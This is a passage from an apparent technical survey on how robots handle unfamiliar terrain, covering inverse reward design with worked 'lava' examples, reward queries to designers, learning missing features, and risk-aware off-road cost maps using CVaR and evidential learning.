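The 20 high-regret scenes reduced the collision cost by 65%, about twice as much as 20 random ones. However, the main comparison used only three test scenes, and average regret fell equally for both sets. On a small wheeled robot driving near a person, generalised regret was 0.307 when a wrong prediction led to a close encounter and 0.053 when it made no difference.

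All of this analysis took place after the drive. Calculating regret requires knowing what the other road users did, so engineers can use it to choose training data but can't use it directly to warn a robot in advance. Nakamura and colleagues leave warnings during the drive to future work.

### When the reward for lava is missing

Measuring regret also requires a reward that is right in hindsight. If a drone's log records a collision with an unfamiliar tree, the reward's existing collision penalty applies whatever kind of tree it was. Lava is harder because Rob's reward has no term for it.

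In the earlier example, five lava cells lie between Rob and the target, and the detour scores −1.3. If the classifier labels all five cells as dirt, Rob calculates a score of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for driving straight across and takes that route. If Alice computes his regret from the log, she gets zero, because the log records the cells as dirt and the straight route was the best one across dirt. Nakamura and colleagues warn that errors in the logged perception can corrupt regret in this way.

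Even with correct labels, Alice must still assign a reward to lava. With a reward of −10 per cell, the straight route scores −50 and the regret is 48.7. If the lava had cooled into harmless rock worth the same as dirt, the regret would be zero.

The detour is better whenever lava is worth less than −0.26 per cell, so she doesn't need lava's exact value to choose the route. But she can't determine from the formula even whether lava is below that threshold. Nakamura and colleagues' version for planners without an explicit reward has the same problem, because it takes its probabilities from the planner's own model. They acknowledge that these probabilities may be poor for interactions far outside the training data, and suggest adding an anomaly detector to catch these interactions.

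## Can a robot infer that its reward was never meant for the new terrain?

Alice's formula gives Rob no usable value for lava. But if Rob knows where Alice tested the formula, he can work out that her tests had no bearing on lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inference inverse reward design (IRD). Rob treats Alice's formula, the proxy reward, as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it given the environment she designed it for. This gives him a probability distribution over possible true rewards, and his planner can then avoid places where those rewards differ.

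IRD assumes that a designer tends to choose a proxy that produces behaviour scoring well on the true reward in the training environment. For example, Alice tries out weights on lawns and dirt paths and keeps a set that makes Rob drive well there. IRD assumes nothing about how those weights perform elsewhere.

### The assumption as a formula

Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a candidate for the true weights, and M̃ the training environment. When Rob drives in M̃ under Alice's proxy, he crosses a certain number of dirt cells, grass cells and so on. The list φ̃ holds the averages of these totals, so the true reward he earns on such drives averages w·φ̃. If w is the true reward, the probability that Alice writes w̃ is

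P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and β measures how good a designer Rob assumes Alice to be. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks one of the best. The normalising constant Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, using the totals each would have produced. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

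Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is how likely each candidate is once Rob has seen Alice's proxy:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The prior P(w) is how likely Rob considered w beforehand, and ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over three dirt cells and one over three grass cells. Alice has two proxies, one for each route, and picks the one that leads Rob over the dirt. Rob assumes a β of 2 and considers four possible true rewards, all with +1 for the target.

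| Dirt, grass and lava weights | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of Alice's choice | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.2, −10 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| +0.1, −0.2, +10 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| −0.2, +0.1, −10 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| −0.2, +0.1, +10 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Alice's choice raises the probability that she prefers dirt to grass from 50% to 86%, but the probability that lava is terrible stays at exactly 50%. The 86% is exp(2.6) / (exp(2.6) + exp(0.8)).

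### Why the lava weight stays unknown

The same thing happens with any number of routes and proxies. Written out, the true reward for a drive is

w·φ = w_dirt φ_dirt + w_grass φ_grass + w_target φ_target + w_lava φ_lava

The training environment contains no lava, so φ_lava is zero whichever proxy Rob follows. The lava term therefore disappears from the numerator of the likelihood and from every term of Z̃(w), so the likelihood doesn't depend on w_lava. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior.

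Alice's formula may contain a zero for lava, but Rob learns nothing from it. If the prior links the weights, he can learn a little indirectly. For example, he might believe that people who dislike driving on grass also tend to dislike other hazards.

The result also depends on Rob having an accurate record of the training environment. If his record wrongly showed lava along a route he took in Alice's tests, her proxy would look like evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

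### Two approximations

The normalising constant is hard to compute because there are usually infinitely many possible proxies, and finding the totals for each requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The software plans a drive for each sampled proxy, records its totals φ_i and computes

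Ẑ(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ_i)

The researchers found that it helped to include the candidate w itself among the sampled proxies.

The second replaces the proxies with trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

where ξ runs over all the trajectories Rob could follow in the training environment. This constant comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. In effect, Rob pretends that Alice gave him β demonstrations whose average totals were φ̃. The better a designer he assumes her to be, the more demonstrations he pretends to have.

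Neither approximation affects the central result, since every trajectory in the training environment has a lava total of zero.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

In practice, Rob represents the posterior by a set of sampled weights, w₁ to w_n. If Rob chooses the trajectory with the highest average reward over these samples, the differences between them don't affect the choice. The average of w_i·φ(ξ) is w̄·φ(ξ), where w̄ is the average of the weights, so the planner needs only w̄.

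In the earlier example, five lava cells lay between Rob and the target, and the detour on dirt scored −1.3. The table shows five sampled lava weights.

| Sampled lava weight | Straight across | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −50 | −1.3 |
| −3 | −15 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.3 |
| +3 | +15 | −1.3 |
| +10 | +50 | −1.3 |
| Average score | 0 | −1.3 |
| Worst score | −50 | −1.3 |

A planner that compares averages drives across the lava. A planner that compares worst scores takes the detour. This second rule is a form of risk-averse planning, and as a formula it chooses the trajectory ξ that maximises

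min over i of w_i·φ(ξ)

Averaging can also lead to the detour if the samples average less than −0.26 per cell. But Rob is then cautious because his prior was pessimistic about lava, and he would take the same route if his prior had the same average and no uncertainty.

### Worst compared with what?

The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, which is a problem for worst-case planning but not for averaging. Adding a constant to every feature shifts each sampled reward by a different amount. This leaves the posterior and the average-reward plan unchanged, but it can change which option has the best worst case.

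Suppose Rob must choose between mud and sand. One sampled reward gives mud 5 and sand 4, and another gives mud 1 and sand 3. The table shows what happens when he measures each option against a different reference.

| Reference | Mud in each sample | Worst for mud | Sand in each sample | Worst for sand | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 1 | 1 | 4, 3 | 3 | Sand |
| Sand | +1, −2 | −2 | 0, 0 | 0 | Sand |
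| Mud | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, +2 | −1 | Mud |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract a reference value c_i from each sampled reward and compare three ways of setting it. The option that serves as the reference then always scores zero, so it wins unless the other option is better in every sample.

If the reference is Rob's starting position, he tends to stay where he is when the samples disagree strongly. If it is the average totals from training, c_i = w_i·φ̃, he tries to drive much as he did in training. The third option compares a trajectory with the others available on the map by setting c_i to log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ.

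The training totals worked best in a preliminary comparison. The researchers believe this is because the test maps resemble the training map, so Rob can usually find a route like those he took in training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation; a robot sent from a park to a volcano, for example, might find no such route.

### A minimum for each step or for the whole path

The planner can look for the worst sample once per trajectory, as in the formula above, or separately at each step:

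Σ over t of min over i of w_i·φ(s_t)

where s_t is the cell Rob occupies at step t. The second version is more cautious, because a different sample can supply the minimum at each step.

Suppose Rob has two samples. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other gives lava +10 and ice −10. A path over one cell of each scores zero under both samples, so the whole-path minimum is zero. The per-step minimum is −10 for the lava plus −10 for the ice, which totals −20, even though neither sample gives both a negative value.

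Taking the minimum at each step made the planner substantially more robust in the preliminary comparison, though it might look needlessly pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that it was more robust because the number of samples is limited. If four unfamiliar terrains each have an independent one-in-ten chance of a very low weight in any sample, only one sample in 10,000 will give very low weights to all four. The chance that a set of 50 samples includes such a sample is about 0.5%. The per-step minimum only requires every terrain to get a very low weight in at least one of the 50 samples, which can be a different sample for each terrain, and the chance of that is about 98%.

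### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which Rob moves in four directions. The test maps had the training map's mix of dirt and grass plus 5% lava. The four conditions differed in what Rob's software received for each cell.

| Condition | Input for each cell | How lava appears |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Under its own indicator |
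| Two sensors | Three indicators from each of two sensors | As grass to one sensor and target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers | As an unfamiliar pattern in those numbers |
| Classifier labels | Dirt, grass or target | Under one of those three labels |

In each condition, a literal planner was compared with two versions of IRD, one for each approximation of the normalising constant. The measure was the share of runs in which Rob entered a lava cell.

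With terrain indicators, IRD entered lava less often than the literal planner and was less drawn to cells where the sensors disagreed. The results on raw observations were similar, even though Alice had forgotten lava and built no indicator for it. Every method did much worse with classifier labels.

The measure favours caution, since a robot that never left its starting cell would score perfectly. The researchers also chose their planner based on its results in the first two conditions, so the raw observations and classifier labels are the fairer test.

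### Disagreeing sensors

In the two-sensor condition, Alice's tests can't show how to divide the weight between the sensors, because they agree on all familiar terrain. Let s be the share of the sensor that reports lava as grass. Lava then scores

−0.2s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 − 1.2s

With s = 0, lava scores +1, the same as the real target, and with s = 1 it scores −0.2. Shares outside 0 to 1 also fit the training data, such as s = 2, which gives lava a score of −1.4.

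The real target scores +1 under every one of these divisions because the two sensors' readings match there. A worst-case planner therefore steers the robot to it without having to identify which sensor is wrong or detect that anything on the map is lava.

### Why labels were harder than raw observations

IRD can work without a lava indicator if lava looks different in some way that Alice's tests didn't cover. In the earlier example with yellowness and brightness, three sets of weights fitted Alice's examples equally well but gave lava rewards of +2.8, +1.45 and −5.9. IRD keeps all three as candidates because they lead to the same driving in training. A worst-case planner then uses the −5.9 value for lava and avoids it.

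With labels, false targets mislead the literal planner, as explained earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute IRD's trouble to a different cause: Rob's training drives now depend on labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 raw numbers. The label jumps from "grass" to "dirt" at some boundary, and the reward jumps with it, while a linear reward can only rise or fall steadily. IRD must therefore find linear weights that reproduce the driving reasonably well and also work out which weights remain uncertain. Finding weights that fit is much easier when Alice writes her proxy directly on the raw numbers.

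If Rob applied IRD to the labels alone, he would do worse still. A lava cell labelled "target" would have the same features as a real target. Alice's tests show that she values targets, so the cell would score well under all the sampled rewards, even in the worst case. Like the distance-based novelty detectors described earlier, IRD can preserve doubt about lava only if its features distinguish lava from familiar terrain. Many of the robots described so far pass only labels or class proportions to the planner, so their engineers would have to give IRD something closer to the raw image.

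### Good surprises and the choice of prior

A worst-case planner avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. A paved path is a more ordinary example. If Alice's tests included no paving, the posterior on its weight also equals the prior, so Rob will go around it on dirt.

The prior therefore determines how Rob behaves on all new terrain. If it allows lava weights only between −0.1 and +1, no sample can fall below −0.26, and Rob will drive straight across the five lava cells. If it allows −1,000, he will accept a very long detour to avoid a single harmless puddle. Rob can use IRD to infer that Alice's reward is uninformative about lava, but someone still has to choose a prior for how bad unknown terrain might be.

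The number of samples also matters. With a bell-curve prior, the lowest of 10 sampled weights is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 below. An engineer who draws more samples to make the inference more accurate therefore also makes the robot more cautious. Some terrain planners average over a fixed share of the worst cases, which is less sensitive to the number of samples.

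### When no candidate is right

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only linear rewards and warn that inverse reward design (IRD) can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Their example is a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values.

The colours in the paper's illustrations show the problem. The target is yellow, grass is green, lava is red and dirt is brown. On a scale from 0 to 1, yellow is (1, 1, 0), green is (0, 1, 0), red is (1, 0, 0), and a typical brown is (0.5, 0.25, 0). Suppose a linear reward with a constant term gives the target +1, grass −0.2 and lava −10. Yellow is red plus green, so the constant has to be −10 − 0.2 − 1 = −11.2. The reward for brown dirt is then

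0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × (−11.2) = −7.85

It should be +0.1. No linear reward on these colours is right for all four terrains, so Rob can't find the true reward among his candidates however much evidence he has.

Such a robot may also become confident in a wrong answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated robot that assumed a linear reward when the true one also depended on interactions between features. The robot became quite certain of its reward but did badly in new environments. A worst-case planner would give it little protection, because the sampled rewards would agree with one another.

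### What else could Alice have chosen?

The normalising constant depends on which proxies Alice could have written, and Rob may be wrong about that too. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the general problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A robot that learns from a person's choice must assume what the alternatives were. If a shopper buys the expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, a robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes paying more.

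In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose Alice can demonstrate only two routes, one with two lava cells and one with three, and she chooses the first. Rob wrongly thinks the other route had no lava. The table shows what Rob concludes if β is 1 and he initially considers lava weights of −1 and +1 equally likely.

| Alternative that Rob assumes | Probability that lava is bad | Probability that lava is good |
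|---|---|---|
| Three lava cells (correct) | 73% | 27% |
| No lava cells (wrong) | 12% | 88% |

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four grids with lava, in which a simulated person demonstrated a route. Most of the robot's errors about which other routes the person could have taken did little harm, and the median regret was zero for every type of error. But one type had a mean regret of 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the two types most similar to it. In that type, the robot wrongly believed that the person could have taken the best route, and it didn't know about some routes that the person could take. The researchers suggest having the robot assume a large set of alternatives, which makes this error less likely.

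Their experiments used demonstrations, but they list proxy rewards as another kind of feedback with the same problem. For Rob, such an error could distort the weights on dirt and grass. It couldn't directly change his uncertainty about lava, because every alternative in a lava-free training environment has a lava total of zero.

### Asking Alice for more

A robot that is uncertain about its reward can ask about it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be essential. Later researchers tried several kinds of questions.

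Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each training environment. Their software treats each reward as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the likelihoods:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

In studies with a grid world and a simulated seven-joint arm, people took 51.4% less time on average when they designed a separate reward for each environment than when they designed one reward for all of them. The resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

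These results come from real people, who tuned the weights with sliders in the grid-world study, whereas the Lavaland designer was simulated. But participants saw the desired route and only had to reproduce it, which is easier than deciding what a robot ought to do. As Ratner and colleagues point out, the software also plans with the average of the posterior, which discards the remaining uncertainty. If none of the environments contains lava, no factor in the product depends on the lava weight. The method makes it easier for Alice to add an environment with lava, because she can write its reward without changing the others.

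In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the robot chooses which rewards to ask Alice about. It shows her a small set, and she picks the one that would produce the best behaviour in the training environment, even if none of them is good. If she were training a flight-booking assistant, her finished reward might show only that she likes a $7 non-stop flight best. The assistant can learn how much she minds flying overnight by asking her to choose between a reward that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight.

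The robot picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

H(answer) − average of H(answer if the true reward were known)

H is entropy, as in the measure of disagreement between networks. In simulations, as few as five answers to randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary IRD, and well-chosen questions did better still. The questions involved only linear rewards, but the software could use the answers to infer true rewards with hundreds of interaction terms. A simulated designer gave all the answers, so real people might find the questions harder.

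This method can't reveal the lava weight either, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Rob asks Alice to choose between two rewards that differ only in whether lava is worth −10 or +10. On a map without lava, both produce the same route, so she has no reason to prefer either. Her answer has one bit of entropy whether or not Rob knows the true reward, so the information gain is zero. On a map with lava across the shortest route, the two rewards produce different routes. If Alice answers reliably and Rob considers the two rewards equally likely, he gains one bit.

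The researchers therefore suggest designing the training environments as well as the questions. For Rob, this means either Alice thinks of lava in advance, or he stops when he first sees it and asks about the map in front of him.

### Teaching the robot a missing feature

An answer about lava is of little use if Rob has no feature for lava. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) developed a way for a robot arm to notice that a feature is missing and learn it from a person.

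The process starts when a person corrects the robot, for example by pushing its arm away as it carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. The software estimates β for that push. A low β means that no weighting of the existing features explains the push well. If β falls below a threshold, the software flags a missing feature and requests help.

The person teaches the feature by moving the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above the laptop to a spot away from it. Each movement is called a "feature trace". The feature should decrease along the trace, so every pair of positions gives the software one comparison. A trace of 39 positions gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, and a small neural network can learn the feature from a few traces. The software then adds the new feature to its list and uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

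Rewards learned from an expert's traces on a real arm were closer to the true ones than those of a network trained on full demonstrations of the task. Twelve other people then taught features in a simulator, and their features were less accurate than the expert's but much better than untrained ones. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to cases without a correction, in which people first teach each feature separately and then demonstrate the whole task.

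Alice could use a few traces to teach Rob to keep away from the edge of a lava field. But the arm in Bobu and colleagues' experiments received the laptop's position directly, as part of a list of joint and object positions plus the rotation of its hand. They leave camera images to future work. Even with this short input, training on positions and rotations together worked poorly because of accidental correlations between them. The online method also begins only when somebody intervenes, and on lava the first correction might come too late.

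### Naming the gap in words

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with features that the robot has but that people didn't demonstrate properly. A person who shows an arm how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay no attention to its distance from a laptop. To represent this, the model gives each feature its own β:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_k w_k φ_k(ξ))

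where k runs over the features. If the β for a feature is zero, every possible weight on that feature makes the demonstrations equally likely. The lava weight has the same problem, but here the cause is the person's attention and not the absence of lava.

To find neglected features, the software measures how much each one varies between demonstrations. If the person controlled the cup's angle carefully, the angle will be similar every time, while a neglected distance will vary widely. The software compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulations where the feature did or didn't matter. It then describes the likely gap, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. It gives the named feature more weight when learning from them.

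In simulation, this usually recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on a real Franka arm with 12 people. The normalised reward rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned.

Most of that difference seems to come from how the software used the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. However, the extra weight makes sense only if the robot has told people which feature to attend to. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and as many people preferred seeing the robot's current behaviour as preferred the explanation. The robot always named the right feature, so the study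 didn't test whether the software could find the gap from real people's demonstrations.

Rob would need more than this method to discover lava. The method requires a list of candidate features, which would have to include lava. A language model might suggest adding it, though Merker and colleagues use one only to remove irrelevant features from an existing list. Even if lava were listed, Rob's lava total would be zero in every demonstration on lawns and dirt paths. Because the total wouldn't vary, its variance wouldn't prompt the software to ask about lava.

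## How do off-road robots price terrain they do not recognise?

Even with inverse reward design, someone has to choose a prior for how bad unknown terrain might be. Engineers of off-road vehicles make a similar choice when they design a cost map, a grid of the surrounding ground with a cost in every cell. Their software can give unfamiliar ground a high cost from the start, estimate a range of possible costs and plan for the high end, or let the vehicle drive on the ground and learn the cost from how rough the ride is. Many systems combine these methods.

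### A number in every cell

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, describe a typical cost map for a full-size all-terrain vehicle. The map covers a square 80 metres on each side, divided into 25,600 cells half a metre wide. For each cell, the software computes 12 features from lidar points, such as height, slope and roughness, and a neural network turns these features into a cost. The planner then looks for the trajectory with the lowest value of

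J = (sum of the costs of the cells occupied at each time step) + κ × (distance left to the goal)

where κ sets how much progress is worth.

This formula needs a number for every cell. If the software left unknown cells blank and the planner counted them as zero, they would have the lowest cost on the map.

A cell can be unknown because the sensors can't see it, such as when it lies behind a ridge, or because it is visible but unlike anything in the training data. One of the 12 features records whether a cell has no lidar points, so the network can recognise unseen ground. Lava in plain view would presumably return points like any other surface, so this feature wouldn't flag it. A system can therefore handle hidden ground well and still assign the wrong cost to unfamiliar ground that it can see.

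### High cost for ground unlike any driven before

Schmid, Atha and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain*, assign a high cost to anything that doesn't resemble ground the vehicle has already crossed. Their software marks on each camera image from a drive where the wheels went over the next four seconds, leaving out any part of the track hidden behind bushes or rocks. An autoencoder then learns to reconstruct the images, but the training loss counts only the pixels on the wheel tracks. Because the network isn't trained to reconstruct anything else, a high reconstruction error suggests ground unlike the tracks, and the software treats it as high risk.

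This method needs no human labels and no examples of crashes. The researchers trained it on about 20 km of driving at each of two Californian sites, the Arroyo Seco and the Mojave Desert. They tested whether reconstruction error separated ground from vegetation in hand-labelled images. The table gives the range of AUROC across four versions of the network.

| Training site | Tested on the Arroyo | Tested on the Mojave |
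|---|---|---|
| Arroyo | 0.82–0.83 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Mojave | 0.73–0.89 | 0.71–0.76 |

The networks trained in the Arroyo did little better than guessing in the Mojave. This is partly because the labels mark all vegetation as risky, and the Mojave has many small bushes that the vehicle could drive over. But the networks trained in the Mojave did clearly better with the same labels. Shadows also caused errors, with about 60% of shadowed ground classed as high risk.

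The change of site did test unfamiliar scenery, but the labels covered only ground and vegetation, so the test included no new kind of hazard. It also used recorded images, and no vehicle used the resulting costs to drive.

A more basic objection is that ground the vehicle hasn't driven on may be safe. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to Wild Visual Navigation, a system for legged robots. The system penalises untraversed ground so heavily that a person must first steer the robot over every type of terrain it will need to cross.

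### The average of the worst cases

Triest and colleagues instead estimate a range of costs by training 16 networks on about an hour of expert driving. Training lowers the cost of cells that the expert visited more often than the planner did, and raises the cost of cells that the planner visited more often. Terrain that neither visited gets no correction, so its cost can be quite different from one network to another.

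The software combines these costs into one using conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, and the engineer chooses what percentage of outcomes to include. Suppose five networks give a patch of ground costs of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, while the familiar road costs 3 per cell. The patch's mean cost is also 3, so a planner that compares means treats the patch and the road as equal. The worst 40% of the patch's costs are 2 and 9, which average 5.5, so a planner that uses CVaR chooses the road.

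The chosen share determines how far the vehicle will drive to avoid the patch. The last column of the table gives the longest road route it would accept instead of driving across ten cells of the patch.

| Share averaged | Cost of the patch per cell | Longest road route |
|---|---|---|
| All five costs | 3 | 10 cells |
| Worst 60% | 4.33 | 14 cells |
| Worst 40% | 5.5 | 18 cells |
| Worst 20% | 9 | 30 cells |

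Papers specify the CVaR setting differently. Some give the share of worst outcomes, while Triest and colleagues give the point where the bad tail begins, so their setting for the worst 40% is 0.6. The vehicle's software computes CVaR separately for each cell, so the bad cases can come from different networks at different points along one route, much as with the per-step minimum in inverse reward design.

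Now suppose the patch is lava with a dull crust, and all five networks mistake it for smooth dirt and give it a cost of 1. The mean, the average of the worst 40% and the average of the worst 20% are all 1. CVaR can't exceed the highest cost any network gives, so no setting produces a warning. The vehicle would leave a road with a cost of 3 per cell and drive onto the lava. D'Amour and colleagues found that similarly trained networks often disagree on unusual inputs, but such disagreement isn't guaranteed.

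Triest and colleagues tested their vehicle on a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh, where it needed 57% fewer human interventions than with a cost map based only on geometry. Changing the risk setting changed how it drove on slopes and in tall grass. The training drives included both, so the trial shows that CVaR is useful on difficult terrain, but not how the networks would rate something completely new.

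### Less evidence, wider predictions

A robot can also get a range of outcomes from a single prediction network. Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, predict traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it was told to reach. The prediction is a set of probabilities over possible traction values, because two similar-looking bushes may slow a robot by different amounts. A second network estimates how common similar terrain features were in the training data, and the software turns this into an amount of evidence, n. The final prediction is

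p = (n₀p₀ + n p̂) / (n₀ + n)

Here p̂ is the first network's prediction, p₀ is a prior that gives every traction value the same probability, and n₀ is the weight of that prior. This approach is called evidential learning.

Suppose there are four possible traction values, n₀ is 4, and the network gives the best traction a probability of 0.9. With 96 units of evidence, the final probability is (4 × 0.25 + 96 × 0.9)/100, or about 0.87. With one unit it is 0.38, and with none it is 0.25. On unfamiliar terrain, where there is little evidence, the prediction therefore spreads out even if the network is confident.

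The planner simulates each route using the average of the lowest portion of the traction distribution. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the lowest 40% of values average 0.2, so the planner simulates the robot moving at a fifth of the commanded speed. The objective is to reach the goal quickly, so low traction counts as lost time. The planner would therefore rate a surface with good traction highly even if it damaged the wheels.

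Cai and colleagues add a separate penalty for terrain whose features were rare in training. They tested it in simulation, using data from one forest for training and another for testing, and picked routes through the most unfamiliar parts of the second forest. As they made the threshold for unfamiliar terrain stricter, the success rate rose by up to 30%, but the robot took longer to reach its goals.

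Another test of the penalty used Spot, a four-legged robot, and only five minutes of training data. The test area contained much taller vegetation than any in training. Without the penalty, the robot was more likely to get stuck and needed people to steer it out. With the penalty, it finished all six trials without help. The terrain was unfamiliar, but only mildly so, because the training data already included shorter vegetation and the test area had no short, rigid obstacles.

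The method also depends on a separate labelling network, which sorts each camera pixel into one of 24 terrain classes. The traction network receives only the class and the height of the ground. If the labelling network classifies lava as "dirt", the lava's features may be as common in the training data as those of real dirt, in which case the evidence will be high. Cai and colleagues warn that their system may fail where the surroundings look too different for the labelling network.

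Their later system, *PIETRA* (2024), uses a physics-based prior when an input is out of distribution. Such a prior could predict that a very steep slope is hard to climb even if no training slope was as steep. It can help only with hazards that its physics describes.

### Cones in the snow

In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system with objects absent from its training data. One network fills in the parts of the map that the sensors can't see, predicts a range of costs for each cell, and predicts a maximum speed. The training data came from about four hours of expert driving in all four seasons, so people didn't have to label any images.

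The software uses CVaR to reduce each cell's range of costs to a single number, and it adjusts the risk setting as the vehicle drives. The setting gradually becomes more conservative above a certain speed and allows gradually more risk below another, so that a vehicle making little progress has a better chance of finding a way forward.

The researchers drove a full-size vehicle around a 1.4 km course in snow. A safety operator took over if a collision looked imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The collision column counts interventions due to obstacles.

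| Method | Collisions | All interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Full system with mean cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula from TerrainNet | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned cost without filling in the map | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

A group of traffic cones on the trail was new to the network, unlike snow. With mean costs, the planner chose a path through the cones. With CVaR, their cost was high enough that the vehicle left the trail and drove around them on the grass. TerrainNet's formula also gave the cones too low a cost, because the predicted terrain classes didn't distinguish them well from the tall plants beside the trail.

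The cones are some of the best evidence that CVaR can help with something truly new. But they were one kind of object on one course, and the totals are too small to show how much safer the method is. CVaR worked there because the network gave the cones a wide range of costs. If a cell's range is narrow, its cost hardly changes with the risk setting, as the paper's illustration shows. CVaR would therefore not correct a confident mistake, just as a mistake goes undetected when five networks agree on it. The researchers call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and suggest that a more principled one might work better out of distribution.

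The worst result in the table came mostly from ground outside the camera's view. Without a network to fill in the map, the software gave a low cost to vegetation there, and the vehicle drove into a dead end. The three methods that filled in the map inferred from the surroundings that the area was probably overgrown, and the vehicle stayed on the trail.

### Hidden ground and undriven ground

*Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (Manoharan, Mundane et al., 2026) deals only with hidden ground. Many surfaces could connect the points that a depth camera measures on either side of a blind spot. The software estimates how much these surfaces could differ, then calculates how much that difference would change the vehicle's tilt and wheel positions. A large blind spot far from the route adds little to the route's penalty, while a small one under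 a wheel can add a lot.

In 180 simulated trials on six terrains, the planner failed 18.9% of the time, compared with 34.4% without its penalty for uncertainty. The researchers argue that avoiding all unseen ground can be too cautious, especially when all the visible ground is steep. Neither this argument nor the simulations involve unfamiliar materials. A robot could measure the shape of lava in full view well, so the lava would add almost no uncertainty.

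Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, use satellite images, aerial lidar and public maps to plan over longer distances. They trained their network on 1,130 km of recorded drives. A recorded track shows that a vehicle could cross the ground, but undriven ground may also be passable, so their training method treats undriven cells as unknown rather than impassable.

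One part of the network predicts where vehicles drive. During training, the software first penalises it for every undriven cell it marks as part of a route. It then corrects this penalty, because some of those cells would also make good routes:

corrected penalty = R_U − πR_P

R_U is the average penalty over undriven cells, R_P is the average penalty the driven cells would get if they counted as undriven, and π is the expected share of route cells.

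Another part of the network produces the cost map, and recorded drives alone were not enough to train it. When the researchers trained only on driven routes, the average scores for busy routes and little-used alternatives between the same points differed by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference rose to 0.200 after they added known roads, past tracks, and rules about terrain shape and lidar brightness.

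In effect, these rules act as a prior on undriven ground. The slope rule sets a target of

exp(−s² / (2 × 0.445²))

for a slope of s radians, which gives 1 on flat ground and 0.5 at about 30 degrees. A flat lava field would get the best possible target from this rule. The other rules might or might not correct it.

Researchers tested the long-range map on a wheeled robot at two sites absent from the training data. On the four routes where they also ran the robot without the map, it drove 13.9% further than a human operator without the map and only 5.5% further when it used the map. Interventions fell from 14 without the map to 2 with it. This shows that the map works in new places, but the grassland, forest, quarries and lakes at these sites were broadly similar to the terrain in the training data.

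The robot met one obstacle that wasn't on its map, a heap of sand. Its short-range planner detected the heap and stopped. The software then added a high-cost area to the long-range map and found another route.

### Learning the cost by driving

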